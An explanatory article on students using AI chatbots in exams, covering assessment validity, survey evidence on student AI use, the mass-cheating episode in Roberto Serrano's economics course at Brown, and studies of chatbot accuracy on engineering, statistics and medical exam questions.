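# Students Using AI Chatbots in Exams: Accuracy, Learning and the Redesign of Assessment

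## What does an exam measure, and what changes when a student can ask a chatbot?

A chatbot is a conversational program built on a large language model, a statistical model that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, students have been able to type or photograph an exam question and get a written answer within seconds. Some students do this during exams or in the homework and essays that lead up to them, either with a teacher's permission or against the rules. Schools and universities disagree about how to respond, partly because they want exams to do several different things.

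The most obvious of these is measurement. A chemistry teacher cannot observe a student's knowledge directly, so the teacher sets twenty questions and treats the answers as a sample of it.

Exams also give students a reason to study. A student who expects a test on reaction mechanisms in June has a reason to learn them in May, and the marked script shows what the student hasn't learned well. *Reconsidering the value of exams in the age of AI*, a University Affairs column that is mostly sceptical of supervised exams, acknowledges that they motivate students and give them feedback. Ransome argues more broadly in *What generative AI reveals about assessment reform in higher education* that assessment shapes what students learn and which knowledge universities and employers come to value.

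Exams also certify students, and an employer or a hospital relies on the transcript without repeating the tests. *Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) says that one of the main reasons assessment matters is that it lets a university vouch to society for what a student has achieved. *Assessment and feedback in higher education reimagined* (Baartman and Quinlan, 2023) lists the purposes of assessment slightly differently, as promoting learning, assuring rigour and communicating employability.

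A chatbot can undermine one of these jobs without affecting another. A student might revise hard for a take-home exam, learn the material, then lose confidence and hand in a chatbot's answers. The exam gave the student a reason to study, but it didn't measure what the student had learned. Anyone who later took the certificate as evidence of that learning would be correct only by chance.

### Validity and academic integrity

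Validity is the degree to which a mark supports the conclusion that somebody draws from it. The joint *Standards* of three American professional bodies in education, psychology and measurement define it formally as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). On this definition, a test's validity depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. A calculus exam might be good evidence that a student can integrate but poor evidence that the student will make a good engineer.

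According to the *Standards* chapter *Validity*, validating a test means building and weighing arguments for and against an intended interpretation of its scores. UNSW's *Valid assessment is a plausible argument not an absolute* makes the same point and warns against sorting assessments into "Exam good, essay bad".

The argument has several links, and a chatbot does not break them all. *When Students Use AI*, a preprint on assessment design, names six: domain, scoring, generalization, explanation, extrapolation and utilization. Take a mark of 80% in a pharmacology exam. Before a nursing school can treat that mark as grounds for letting the student handle medicines, it has to believe all of the following:

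- the questions represent the subject (domain);
- the marker scored the answers properly (scoring);
- the student would do about as well on a different set of questions (generalization);
- an understanding of pharmacology produced the answers (explanation);
- that understanding will carry over to a hospital ward (extrapolation);
- a pass at this mark is a sensible basis for the decision (utilization).

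If a chatbot wrote the answers, they are no longer evidence of what the student understands, so the score gives no basis for predicting how the student will perform on the ward. This is true even if the questions are good and the marking is correct, and even though the chatbot would probably get about 80% on the next paper too.

Academic integrity is separate from validity. In everyday use it means keeping to the rules. Scholars, as Dawson and colleagues summarise, usually define it as a set of values: honesty, trust, fairness, respect, responsibility and courage. They add that a student who avoids cheating only for fear of getting caught has shown none of these values. Two cases show how far integrity and validity can diverge.

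In one, a lecturer sets an essay on the causes of the First World War and allows AI without limit. A student pastes in the title, submits whatever comes out and openly declares having done so. Nobody has broken a rule or deceived anyone, and yet the mark mainly reflects how well a chatbot writes about July 1914. Partial permission may not help much. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025), in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, a resource that Australia's higher education regulator commissioned, warn that allowing any AI use in effect allows it for the whole task in most cases. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), writing about science and engineering courses, likewise hold that unrestricted access lets students outsource the task and so undermines validity. (If the course had set out to teach students to direct and check a chatbot's work, the mark might mean rather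 more, though probably not for a student who did neither.)

In the other case the rules forbid chatbots. A student in a mathematics exam works out an integral, gets 7/3, secretly checks a chatbot on a phone, sees the same answer and changes nothing. This is plainly cheating, but the mark is the same as it would have been without the phone, and it accurately reflects what the student can do. An examiner who finds the phone cannot know this. Dawson and colleagues therefore consider giving no credit for that part of the exam "simply assessment, not punishment", because nobody can be sure that the student could do it alone.

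They go on to argue that validity should replace cheating as the main concern. On their view, AI use becomes unacceptable when it threatens validity, and an assessment is badly designed if it depends on students avoiding AI but cannot stop them from using it. This approach is practical because a university can redesign an exam more easily than it can make its students more honest. It also explains why an unenforced ban achieves so little. If most students obey the ban, most of the marks are still informative, but the marker cannot tell which ones.

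Dawson and colleagues' argument is weaker on fairness. They relay the argument that one student's unearned grade takes nothing from anyone else when everyone who meets a fixed standard passes. That may be true of a driving test, but when a medical school has a limited number of places, each applicant who gets in by cheating on the entrance exam takes a place from someone else. They also concede that graduates who lack the required skills devalue their classmates' degrees. So honesty still matters for reasons beyond measuring skill accurately, even if validity is the better guide to designing the exam.

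### How a chatbot answers an exam question

A chatbot converts a typed or photographed question into numbers, then builds its reply one fragment of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace its confident errors to two causes: learning to predict text cannot reliably teach a model facts that rarely recur in that text, and the tests developers use to compare models reward a lucky guess but give nothing for "I don't know". A chatbot's wrong answers can therefore be as fluent as its right ones.

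A student who tries to spot a chatbot's wrong answers by their tone will miss most of them. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and coded the wording of the replies. On clear questions, 22.3% of wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might", compared with 8.2% of correct answers, so a hedge is only a weak warning sign. The researchers ran these models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best chatbots of late 2026.

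Those do much better, though not evenly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When scoring required four correct answers in a row on each of four close variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, which is a reason for caution when the exam question is a photographed graph or circuit diagram. Neither study involved students or real exam papers.

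### Exam formats and how exposed they are

How easily a student can consult a chatbot depends mostly on who is watching and which devices are within reach. The ratings below are rough estimates of exposure to forbidden use.

| Format | Usual conditions | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised closed-book exam | A person watches; no notes, no devices | Low, but phones and wearables get in |
| Supervised open-book exam | A person watches; students may use notes or other listed materials | Low on paper; much higher if students work on their own connected laptops |
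| Remote supervised exam | Students work at home while a person or monitoring software watches through the computer | Uncertain, and higher than in an exam hall |
| Take-home exam | Hours or days to finish; nobody watches | High |
| Coursework | Essays, problem sets or projects over weeks; nobody watches most of the work | High |

In an open-book exam, students may use notes or other listed materials, but the examiner has to state separately whether they may use a chatbot. Take-home exams and most coursework are unsupervised, so nobody checks what help a student uses, and the type of task matters less than it once did. The Australian National University lists essays, multiple-choice quizzes and summaries as particularly vulnerable, and these make up much of what universities set.

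The remote exam is the hardest to rate. The University of Edinburgh's *At-home closed-book assessments* recommends online supervision for such exams but warns that it cannot guarantee security. Students score lower in remotely supervised exams than in unsupervised online ones, and researchers have taken this as a sign that supervision deters cheating. However, in 2024 Dawson and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed evidence that remote supervision detects cheating effectively.

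In an exam hall, a student would reach a chatbot through a device they carry or wear, such as a phone. *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level*, from England's exams regulator, Ofqual, covers the main school exams that pupils take at about 16 and 18. It lists 2,225 penalties for phones and other communication devices in summer 2025, or 44.3% of all student malpractice cases. Only 0.3% of the nearly 1.4 million students received a penalty for malpractice of any kind. But the device figure leaves out students who weren't caught and includes device offences of all sorts, so it cannot show how many students consulted a chatbot.

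Wearables are newer. In Ofqual's *Cheating in exams with high-tech smart devices poses growing threat*, from June 2026, the chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, named smart watches and possibly smart glasses as the next problem. Sellers were then advertising glasses and invisible earpieces on social media. According to the University of Central Florida, sophisticated AI glasses went on general sale in late 2025, including a model whose display only the wearer can see. College Board's *AP Exam Security Policy*, which covers the American exams that many high school students take for university credit, now prohibits smart glasses outright. In tests taken on a computer, a chatbot can also run in the web browser, in another tab, in an add-on or as a built-in assistant.

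Some universities now sort their tasks into secure assessment, where they can be confident that the student did the work under the stated conditions, and open assessment, where students may use AI. But a chatbot-proof exam can still measure the wrong thing. The University Affairs column quotes the education consultant Sarah Aiono, who argues that recall under time pressure is a poor stand-in for understanding, because one student may memorise material without being able to use it while another understands it deeply and freezes. This complaint is much older than ChatGPT.

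### Four questions, and the studies that can answer them

Arguments about chatbots in exams tend to confuse four questions. Suppose a student gets 90% on a take-home statistics exam with a chatbot's help. The first question is whether the answers are right, which a marker can check against the answer key without knowing who wrote them. The second is whether the student earned the mark honestly, which depends on what the rules allowed and what the student disclosed. The third is whether someone could infer from the mark that the student understands statistics. The fourth is whether the student learned any statistics while doing the exam. A marker can't tell that from the script, and finding out takes a later test without the chatbot.

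News reports often cover whether AI can answer exam questions correctly and leave readers to infer the rest. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) describes a controlled test at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which engineers used AI glasses to generate answers to an undergraduate exam. The answers scored 92.5%, which would have ranked in the top five of more than 100 students. This is strong evidence that the device can produce good answers to that exam, but not evidence of how many students cheat this way or what those students know.

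Researchers who study actual students use four main designs. In a randomised experiment, they assign students by chance to work with or without a chatbot, so any difference between the groups larger than chance would explain comes from the chatbot. In a crossover study, every student works under both conditions in turn and serves as their own comparison, although what they learn in one round can affect the next. A before-and-after comparison uses marks from before and after chatbots arrived, but an easier paper or a stronger class can look like an effect of AI. A correlation shows whether students who use chatbots more also score higher or lower, but it cannot by itself show why, since struggling students may be more likely to ask for help.

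Researchers often compare results from tests with different marking scales by converting them into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. This puts the results on a common scale, but it does not make the situations studied alike. Few studies have observed students using a chatbot during an exam. Most research on learning concerns homework or practice, often followed by an unaided exam, which students take without a chatbot so that researchers can see what they know by themselves. A finding about students who have a chatbot do ten weeks of problem sets and then sit an unaided exam is weak evidence about students who work through every problem and have a chatbot only on exam day, and vice versa.

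## How many students use chatbots in assessments, and how do we know?

Nearly all British undergraduates now use AI at some point while preparing assessed work. It is much harder to know how many use a chatbot in an exam that forbids it, because students who do have good reason to hide it. Researchers can survey students, count those who get caught, or compare marks from supervised and unsupervised tests. Most surveys cover only coursework or don't separate it from exams. The evidence about an actual exam comes mainly from one economics course at Brown University in the United States.

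### What students tell surveys

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, which a polling company conducted for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. In the poll, 95% said they had used AI in some way that academic year, but this figure doesn't measure chatbot use alone, because the list of uses included Google Translate, Grammarly and automatic captions on YouTube. Only 56% reported generating text with a tool such as ChatGPT, down from 64% a year earlier.

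A separate question covered the use of tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in assessed work. Here, 94% of respondents had used them in at least one of the ways listed, compared with just over half two years before. The most common uses were having a concept explained (61%) and having an article summarised (49%), which many lecturers wouldn't object to. A quarter had edited AI-generated text before including it in their work, and 12% had included it unedited, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

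The share of students who cheated could be lower or higher than that 12%. Some of the 12% may have been following the rules, since students were asked what they had "ever done", not whether it was allowed, and Stephenson and Armstrong point out that many courses now encourage or require AI. But a student who gets a chatbot to explain the solution to a graded problem, then writes it out by hand, would probably tick "explain concepts" and not be counted in the 12%.

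American figures are patchier. In the Fortune article *'Humanity has chosen to become idiots'*, Gioino (2026) cites a figure that 57% of US college students use AI in their coursework every week. Gioino also mentions that 47% of surveyed Harvard seniors admitted to cheating, but doesn't say how much of it involved AI. The Next Web's *'We cannot choose to become idiots'* cites a survey in which 29.9% of Princeton students admitted cheating on at least one exam or assignment, mostly with AI.

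| What the figure covers | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI use, including translation and captions | UK undergraduates (Stephenson and Armstrong) | 95% |
| Any generative AI use in preparing assessed work | UK undergraduates (Stephenson and Armstrong) | 94% |
| Weekly AI use in coursework | US college students (Gioino) | 57% |
| Cheating on an exam or assignment, mostly with AI | Princeton students (The Next Web) | 29.9% |
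| AI-generated text put straight into assessed work | UK undergraduates (Stephenson and Armstrong) | 12% |

None of these figures measures only forbidden chatbot use during an exam. They also come from different students answering different questions, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless.

### Students admit less than they do

Even an anonymous survey depends on students admitting that they use chatbots. Potasznik and Haehn (2026), in *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning*, tried to measure under-reporting at the University of Massachusetts, Boston. They asked students how much they used large language models and how much they thought their peers did, then treated the difference as an index of under-reporting, on the assumption that people will attribute to others what they'd rather not admit about themselves.

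In the survey, 78% of the students said they asked AI to explain concepts. None said they used it to generate answers for graded work, but they thought their peers used it for graded assignments far more than they did themselves.

The sample had only 19 students, 13 from computing courses and six from engineering, and professors taking part in the study recruited most of them. If 15% of all students generated graded answers this way, a random sample of 19 would still include none of them about one time in twenty, even if everyone told the truth. The gap between what students reported about themselves and about their peers could also have explanations other than dishonesty. Students may overestimate how much their classmates cheat, or those who volunteer for a professor's survey may cheat less than the rest.

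Still, other answers make it reasonable to believe that students under-report their AI use. A third of the students worried, when they used AI, that professors would punish them for it. A biology professor who required students to log their AI use told the researchers that some handed in partial logs and others wouldn't admit to any use. But the study is too small to be used to correct another survey's figures.

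Under-reporting probably distorts some answers much more than others. In the British survey, the share of students who said they had used AI in a given way differed by only four percentage points, on average, from the share who considered that use acceptable. Students therefore had little reason to hide most of the uses they reported. The 94% is likely to be about right, but the 12% may well be too low.

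### Why misconduct records undercount

Misconduct records don't rely on confessions, but they have a worse problem, which is that they miss any cheating that nobody catches and reports. The device penalties that Ofqual publishes for English school exams come from supervised exam halls. With unsupervised work, a case is recorded only if a teacher notices something, decides that reporting it is worth the trouble and can produce evidence against a named student. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams* (2026) describes Brown's process, in which an associate dean reviews every allegation and a standing committee handles the academic code.

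The number of reported cases could rise because more students are cheating, because teachers are more suspicious, or because the reporting form is simpler, and it could fall because teachers have given up on reporting. A procedure that deals with students one at a time works least well when half the class is under suspicion, as roughly happened at Brown.

Comparing scores avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on students' admissions or misconduct cases. The basic comparison is between students' scores on unsupervised and supervised assessments. Other indirect methods include a Purdue University estimate for programming homework and hidden instructions that examiners plant in exam questions.

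### Roberto Serrano's course at Brown

Roberto Serrano is an economist at Brown who specialises in game theory. In December 2025 a gunman killed two students on the campus and wounded nine, including two of Serrano's students. Pascual (2026) reports in *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University*, published in the Spanish newspaper El País, that Serrano made the spring exams in Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory take-home so that students would not have to sit them in a classroom. The exams were closed-book, and he asked whether certain statements still held after he changed some of the assumptions in models from class. He made the exams harder than usual because time was practically unlimited.

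The 86 students took the midterm on March 5. They averaged 96 out of 100, and 40 of them scored 100. In previous years the average was between 65 and 80, or as high as 85 according to the Herald. One question had a short, direct proof, but when Serrano and the graders gave the question to ChatGPT, it produced a convoluted proof by contradiction (which assumes the claim is false and shows that this leads to an absurdity). The same strange argument appeared in dozens of scripts.

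Serrano told the class that the final would be in person, and that only the final would count if its results were very different from the midterm's. The final lasted three hours and the average was 48.6, according to Svrluga (2026) in the Washington Post story *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*. Gioino reports that 59 students took it and 19 failed. TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* adds that three students scored zero and that Serrano lowered the pass mark from 50% to 40%. It isn't clear whether the 19 who failed scored below 50% or below 40%.

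The reports disagree about how many students dropped the course. Gioino and Svrluga both write that 27 did. Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026), a blog post with long excerpts from Inside Higher Ed, says that 18 dropped the course and another 9 didn't take the final. Together, these 27 students account for the difference between the original 86 and the 59 who sat the final. Pascual says that 89 students took the midterm, but this looks like a mistake, because the same article reports 59 students present at the final and 27 absent, which adds up to 86.

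Of the 27 students who left, 22 (81%) had scored 100 on the midterm, compared with 18 (31%) of the 59 who stayed. You'd expect the reverse if the perfect scores belonged to the students who knew the most economics.

### Could something other than cheating explain the gap?

The departures don't explain the drop between the midterm and the final. Based on the published numbers, the 59 students who stayed must have averaged at least 93 on the midterm, whatever the other five leavers scored. The average for those 59 therefore fell by about 45 points or more. If the leavers had been the heaviest chatbot users and had sat the final, the overall average would probably have been even lower.

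The rise in enrolment is a more serious complication. Serrano had never taught more than 30 students in this course, and once had only eight. This time the syllabus listed take-home exams, and 86 signed up. Many of the extra students may have been weaker at mathematical economics than the small, keen groups of earlier years, whether or not they planned to cheat. That would make a score of 48.6 on the final less surprising. It would not explain the midterm, since a weaker class should not average 96 on a harder paper.

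The exams also differed in time and content. Unlimited time helps honest students, particularly with proofs, and a final often covers more material than a midterm. But earlier classes also took a midterm and then a final, and Serrano says this was by far the lowest final average in the course's history. TechSpot reports that the previous low was 65%. These comparisons are useful, but the earlier classes were small and took both exams in person.

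Serrano moved the exam out of the classroom because people had been shot in one. Another possible explanation is that some students did worse than they could have when they sat the final in a room full of people a few months later. No published figure separates this effect from the others.

None of this explains the odd proof, though. Extra time might help a student find a proof, but it wouldn't lead dozens of students to the same contrived one that ChatGPT had produced. Serrano also told the Herald that students who often studied together had handed in "absolutely identical" exams, with points lost on the same questions. Some of them may never have opened ChatGPT themselves, but copied from a friend who had used it. This is still cheating, but the number of cheats could differ from the number of chatbot users.

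The evidence of widespread cheating on the midterm is very strong, and Serrano estimates that at least 50 students cheated. The 47-point gap between the two exams is much less informative. The Next Web treats them as the same test when it concludes that if you take the AI away, "half the apparent knowledge goes with it". Some of the gap came from outside help on the midterm, but some may have come from a weaker class, a shorter exam, fear, or students not studying because they expected another take-home. We can't determine how much each contributed from one class without a comparison group.

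### Why the scores cannot convict one student

If 50 students cheated, as many as 36 did not, and we can't tell from the averages which students cheated. An honest student might score 90 at home after working on the proofs all weekend, then run out of time in the final and get 55. Someone who pasted the questions into a chatbot could have similar marks.

TechSpot suggests that only two students probably took the tests without AI, because each student's two scores were close. One got 95.5 and then 95, and the other got 55 and then 59. The second student had the lowest midterm mark in the class and was the only one to improve. TechSpot's reading is too harsh on everyone else, since an honest student would quite possibly score lower under time pressure. It may also be too generous to the top scorer, who could have used a chatbot at home and known the material anyway. There is no sign of this,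 but the scores can't rule it out. The 27 students who left have no second score to compare.

The contrived proof is better evidence against an individual, but a student could have got it from a classmate, and proof by contradiction is a standard technique. To build a case, someone would have to read each script and talk to the students.

### Brown's response, and the confessions

Brown wanted that kind of case. Serrano says he sent his data to senior officials and then to the committee on the academic code. Gioino and Pascual report that he eventually received a note calling the incident "a wake-up call", while Inside Higher Ed says he got no reply from the committee. After he went public in late June, the committee asked him for a separate complaint against each suspected student, with copies of the exams. Brown's spokesman, Brian Clark, said in July that university leaders had explained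 the procedure and that Serrano had not supplied the necessary details. A university shouldn't punish people based on a histogram, but a professor asked to prepare dozens of separate cases will probably not prepare any.

In the same weeks Brown published a wider report on AI in teaching. Inside Higher Ed quotes its advice that faculty "de-emphasize punishment", which the blogger took as softness towards the cheats. The dates don't support reading the report as a reaction to Serrano's class. According to Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), the committee began work in March 2025 and delivered a draft in February 2026, before the midterm, though administrators and faculty gave feedback afterwards. Brown University's *Q&A* (2026), from August, lists updating the academic codes among the longer-term recommendations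 and reports that an expanded committee has given faculty sample AI statements for their syllabuses.

The Korea Daily's *AI cheating* (November 23, 2026) reports that 53 of the 86 students, or 62%, admitted using AI tools after Serrano encouraged them to come forward. He had cancelled the midterm so that nobody would get a zero for telling the truth, gave the final more weight and set an essay on what a university education is for. According to the same article, Brown could not open a formal investigation because it lacked concrete evidence, so a count of formal cases would have missed all 53 students.

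The figure fits well with Serrano's earlier estimate of at least 50, but it calls for some caution. Gioino, Pascual and Svrluga, writing in June and July, don't mention any confessions, and The Korea Daily doesn't explain how Serrano collected them or whether they include students who had dropped the course. Students who admitted to "using AI tools" might have done anything from checking one step to pasting in the whole exam. The 62% rate also comes from a class that had signed up for take-home exams, so it would be a poor estimate for students in general.

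## How accurate are chatbots' answers in specialist subjects?

A student who copies a chatbot's proof into an exam, as many in Serrano's class at Brown seem to have done, is relying on the proof being right. How likely that is depends on the subject and the chatbot, and even more on the kind of question. The leading chatbots of 2025 often answered at least four in five text-only questions from university exams correctly. They did much worse on questions that involved circuit diagrams or long derivations, sometimes getting only about half right.

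Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers putting questions to chatbots without involving students. The main exception is a bioprocess engineering course where students used chatbots in real exams. Most of the questions come from exams, but some come from coursework or revision materials.

Scores also go out of date quickly. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, checked 40 studies and found that the newest model in each had a median age of 281 days when the study appeared, or 395 days among the 25 journal articles. Thirty-five of the 40 studies included a model whose developer had already released a successor. Iacono picked the studies by hand, so they may not be typical. None of the exam studies below tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so a student in December 2026 can probably get better answers than most of these scores suggest.

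### Engineering and computer science

*Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a 2024 study at the Swiss technical university EPFL, found that GPT-4 scored above 50% in 83% to 100% of courses, depending on the degree programme, but above 70% in only 23% to 50% of them. These results are already out of date.

In October 2025, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad gave four chatbots 433 multiple-choice questions from Iran's doctoral entrance exams in electrical and computer engineering, in Persian and in English (*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, 2026). GPT-5 got 79.9% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.4%, Grok 4 71.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 71.3%. The language made little difference to these totals.

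The researchers had no scores for human candidates, so we can't tell whether 80% would be enough for a doctoral place. They also didn't switch off web search, and the exam papers and answer keys were already public, so they treat the scores as upper limits on what the models could do without looking anything up. A student with a new exam paper couldn't find the answer key online.

A 2025 University of Illinois study compared ChatGPT with students on a semester's graded work, not just an exam. ConsumerAffairs' *Can ChatGPT pass your college class?* reports that aerospace engineers gave the free version the same assignments as students on a control systems course, including mathematics problems, coding projects and analytical writing. With minimal effort from the engineers, ChatGPT earned 82.24%, a low B, while the class averaged 84.99%.

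Scores are well below this when the problems are long and the marking is strict. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 449 university problems, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering, and left out multiple-choice questions and anything its experts thought too simple. No students took the test. The best model tested, a February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.69% of the problems right. A problem counted as right only if every value it asked for was correct. With partial credit for each correct value, the same model averaged 66%, and a human marker would probably give some credit for the method too.

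Two sets of computer science exam questions on data structures give some idea of how fast chatbots' scores are changing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025) tested mid-2024 versions of two chatbots on old exams from Tel Aviv University. GPT-4o got 57% of the multiple-choice questions right and Claude 3.5 got 62%, compared with 28% expected from random guessing. On the 39 questions about data structures and algorithm design in the Iranian papers, the four chatbots of 2025 got between 81% and 87% right. The exams differ and the later chatbots may have searched the web, so the gap isn't a precise measure of progress. Neither study compared the chatbots with students.

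### The bioprocess engineering exams

Bioprocess engineers use living cells to make products such as medicines. In *Generative AI in graduate bioprocess engineering exams*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on real exam papers in the subject. The papers included multiple-choice questions, short-answer questions and long questions with calculations. The researchers also let students use chatbots in exams.

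GPT-4o, working alone, scored about 70 out of 100 on two of the exams. OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 and two Chinese models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek R1, all scored above 84, which put them ahead of 96% of the people who took the exams. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so this improvement took less than a year. The scores come from what Xiao and colleagues call "optimized conditions", so a student typing in a hurry might do worse.

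The students scored 36% more on average when they could use chatbots than in exams with only textbooks and notes. If this is a relative increase, a class that averaged 60 with books would average about 82 with a chatbot. But the figure measures the chatbot's effect only if the exams were equally hard and the students equally prepared, which isn't clear from the study's abstract.

Students' scores rose further as they gained experience with the tools, especially the scores of students with disabilities. But students who had used chatbots for longer had probably also covered more of the course, which could also explain the rise. A later experiment at Georgia Tech, *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams*, handled this better by giving two groups the same midterm and letting only one use chatbots.

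The chatbots' solo scores don't have this problem, because the models answered the same exam papers. They also support Xiao and colleagues' concern about fairness. A student with o3 could get answers worth at least 14 marks more than a classmate with GPT-4o, so an examiner who doesn't specify which chatbot students may use is allowing them quite different amounts of help.

### Statistics, medicine and law

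Two studies from 2026 reported surprisingly low scores compared with those results. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, from high school to doctoral level. Grok 4.3 did best, with 78.1% of its answers right, and Gemini 2.0 did worst, with 54.8%. The study included no human comparison.

McGee and colleagues suggest that statistics demands conceptual understanding that a model can't get by picking the most plausible-sounding option. That may partly explain the results, but the set-up also matters. A third of the questions included an image. The researchers also submitted each question separately, even though up to seven questions in the high school exam depended on an earlier result that the model never saw. A student who photographed the whole page would have supplied that result. When almost every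 model disagreed with the answer key, the researchers checked it and found it was wrong on two questions.

The German medical scores are even lower. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical students' revision flashcards and had physicians judge the answers. Accuracy ranged from 17.8% for Gemma 3 4B to 66.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

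Chatbots are probably better at German medicine than this study's scores suggest. The study was mainly about whether AI can mark such answers, and the models that wrote them were small or cheap ones on their lowest reasoning settings. The researchers also drew four fifths of the questions from those where no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, which made the set harder. On the other fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 92.5%. In 2023, GPT-4 had already scored 88.1% on German state medical exams, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, while students averaged 74.6%, although those questions were multiple choice.

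*Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*, published in October 2025, reports that OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 39 of 40 social science questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. People using the same commercial question bank averaged 64%, but they were presumably still revising and might have done better on the day of the exam. The 40 questions covered only one part of the syllabus, so the result doesn't show how o1 would do on the rest.

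Results in dentistry are more mixed. *Artificial intelligence and immersive digital technologies in periodontal education*, a 2026 review, describes one study in which ChatGPT-4 outscored senior trainees in gum disease, and another in which dental students scored 21.5 out of 25 and ChatGPT-4 scored 20.

The best-known result in law dates from March 2023, when an ABA Journal headline cited by McGee and colleagues put ChatGPT's score on the American bar exam near the 90th percentile. None of the newer studies in the table covers law, accounting or finance. Lecturers in those subjects would learn more from testing current chatbots on last year's exam than from any of these scores.

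| Subject | Source | Models and date | Format | Score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and computer engineering | Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad | GPT-5 and three others, October 2025 | Multiple choice | 71.3% to 79.9% | None |
| Aerospace control | ConsumerAffairs | Free ChatGPT, 2025 | A semester's assignments | 82.24% | Class average 84.99% |
| Bioprocess engineering | Xiao and colleagues | GPT-4o and five newer models, 2025 | Mixed, with calculations | About 70; newer models above 84 | Newer models beat 96% of test-takers |
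| Physics, mathematics, engineering | Gao, Yang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, February 2026 | Long problems | 59.69% | None |
| Data structures | Gabay and colleagues | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, mid-2024 versions | Multiple choice | 57% and 62% | None |
| Statistics | McGee and colleagues | 15 models, 2026 | Multiple choice | 54.8% to 78.1% | None |
| German clinical questions | Philipp and colleagues | Five small or cheap models, 2026 study | Open response | 17.8% to 66.0% | None |
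| Medical social science | *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* | o1, 2025 study | Licensing-exam style | 97.5% | Question-bank users 64% |

### Which questions still cause errors

Chatbots' most consistent weakness is interpreting pictures. On the Iranian papers, all four chatbots did worse on questions with a figure, by 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every electronics question had a figure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 53% of them correctly. Two of the chatbots did much worse in electrical engineering than in computer engineering, apparently because they had trouble reading the diagrams rather than with the engineering itself. The difference disappeared once Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad took account of the figures.

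A chatbot that misreads a circuit diagram and connects a resistor to the wrong terminal may then solve the wrong circuit correctly, and longer reasoning doesn't help much with such misreadings. Kelly and colleagues tested models on tasks that people find easy. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. Across all the models, the most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

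Long calculations go wrong for a different reason. One early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a chatbot gets each step right 95% of the time and never catches its own mistakes, it will get a ten-step derivation right only about 60% of the time. Gao, Yang and colleagues found a pattern like this when they split the instructors' solutions into steps. Strong models could often do a single step as a separate question, but they lost track of the intermediate results in a long derivation. The models also took more steps than the instructors did, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

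Giving a model one correct intermediate answer helped nearly as much as giving it a long series of sub-questions. Many exam papers already include such answers. A question that says "show that the velocity is 3 m/s, then find the energy lost" is meant to help students who get stuck on the first part, but it presumably helps chatbots too.

Open-ended questions are harder for chatbots than multiple choice, but guessing can make the difference look bigger than it is. In Illinois, ChatGPT earned an A on structured questions and 62% on open-ended ones. In the Tel Aviv exams, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored 47% and 49% on closed short-answer questions, about ten points less than on multiple choice. But random guessing would score 28% on the multiple-choice questions. If we assume that the chatbots guessed at random whenever they couldn't answer a question, they could answer about 40% and 47% of the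 multiple-choice questions, which is no better than on the short-answer ones.

Multiple-choice options can also help a chatbot in other ways, since it can rule some out or work backwards from them. Philipp and colleagues cite a study in which performance on medical questions fell by 39% when researchers removed the options. But GPT-4 did very well on short answers and essays in 2024, according to *The model student*, and beat the student average in seven of nine graduate biomedical exams. It did badly on figures with simulated data and on questions that needed a hand-drawn answer.

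Chatbots have difficulty with local or course-specific questions when they lack the necessary information, as with the statistics questions that relied on an earlier result. If an examiner asks for "the method from Tuesday's lecture", a chatbot can't reliably identify it unless the student uploads the slides.

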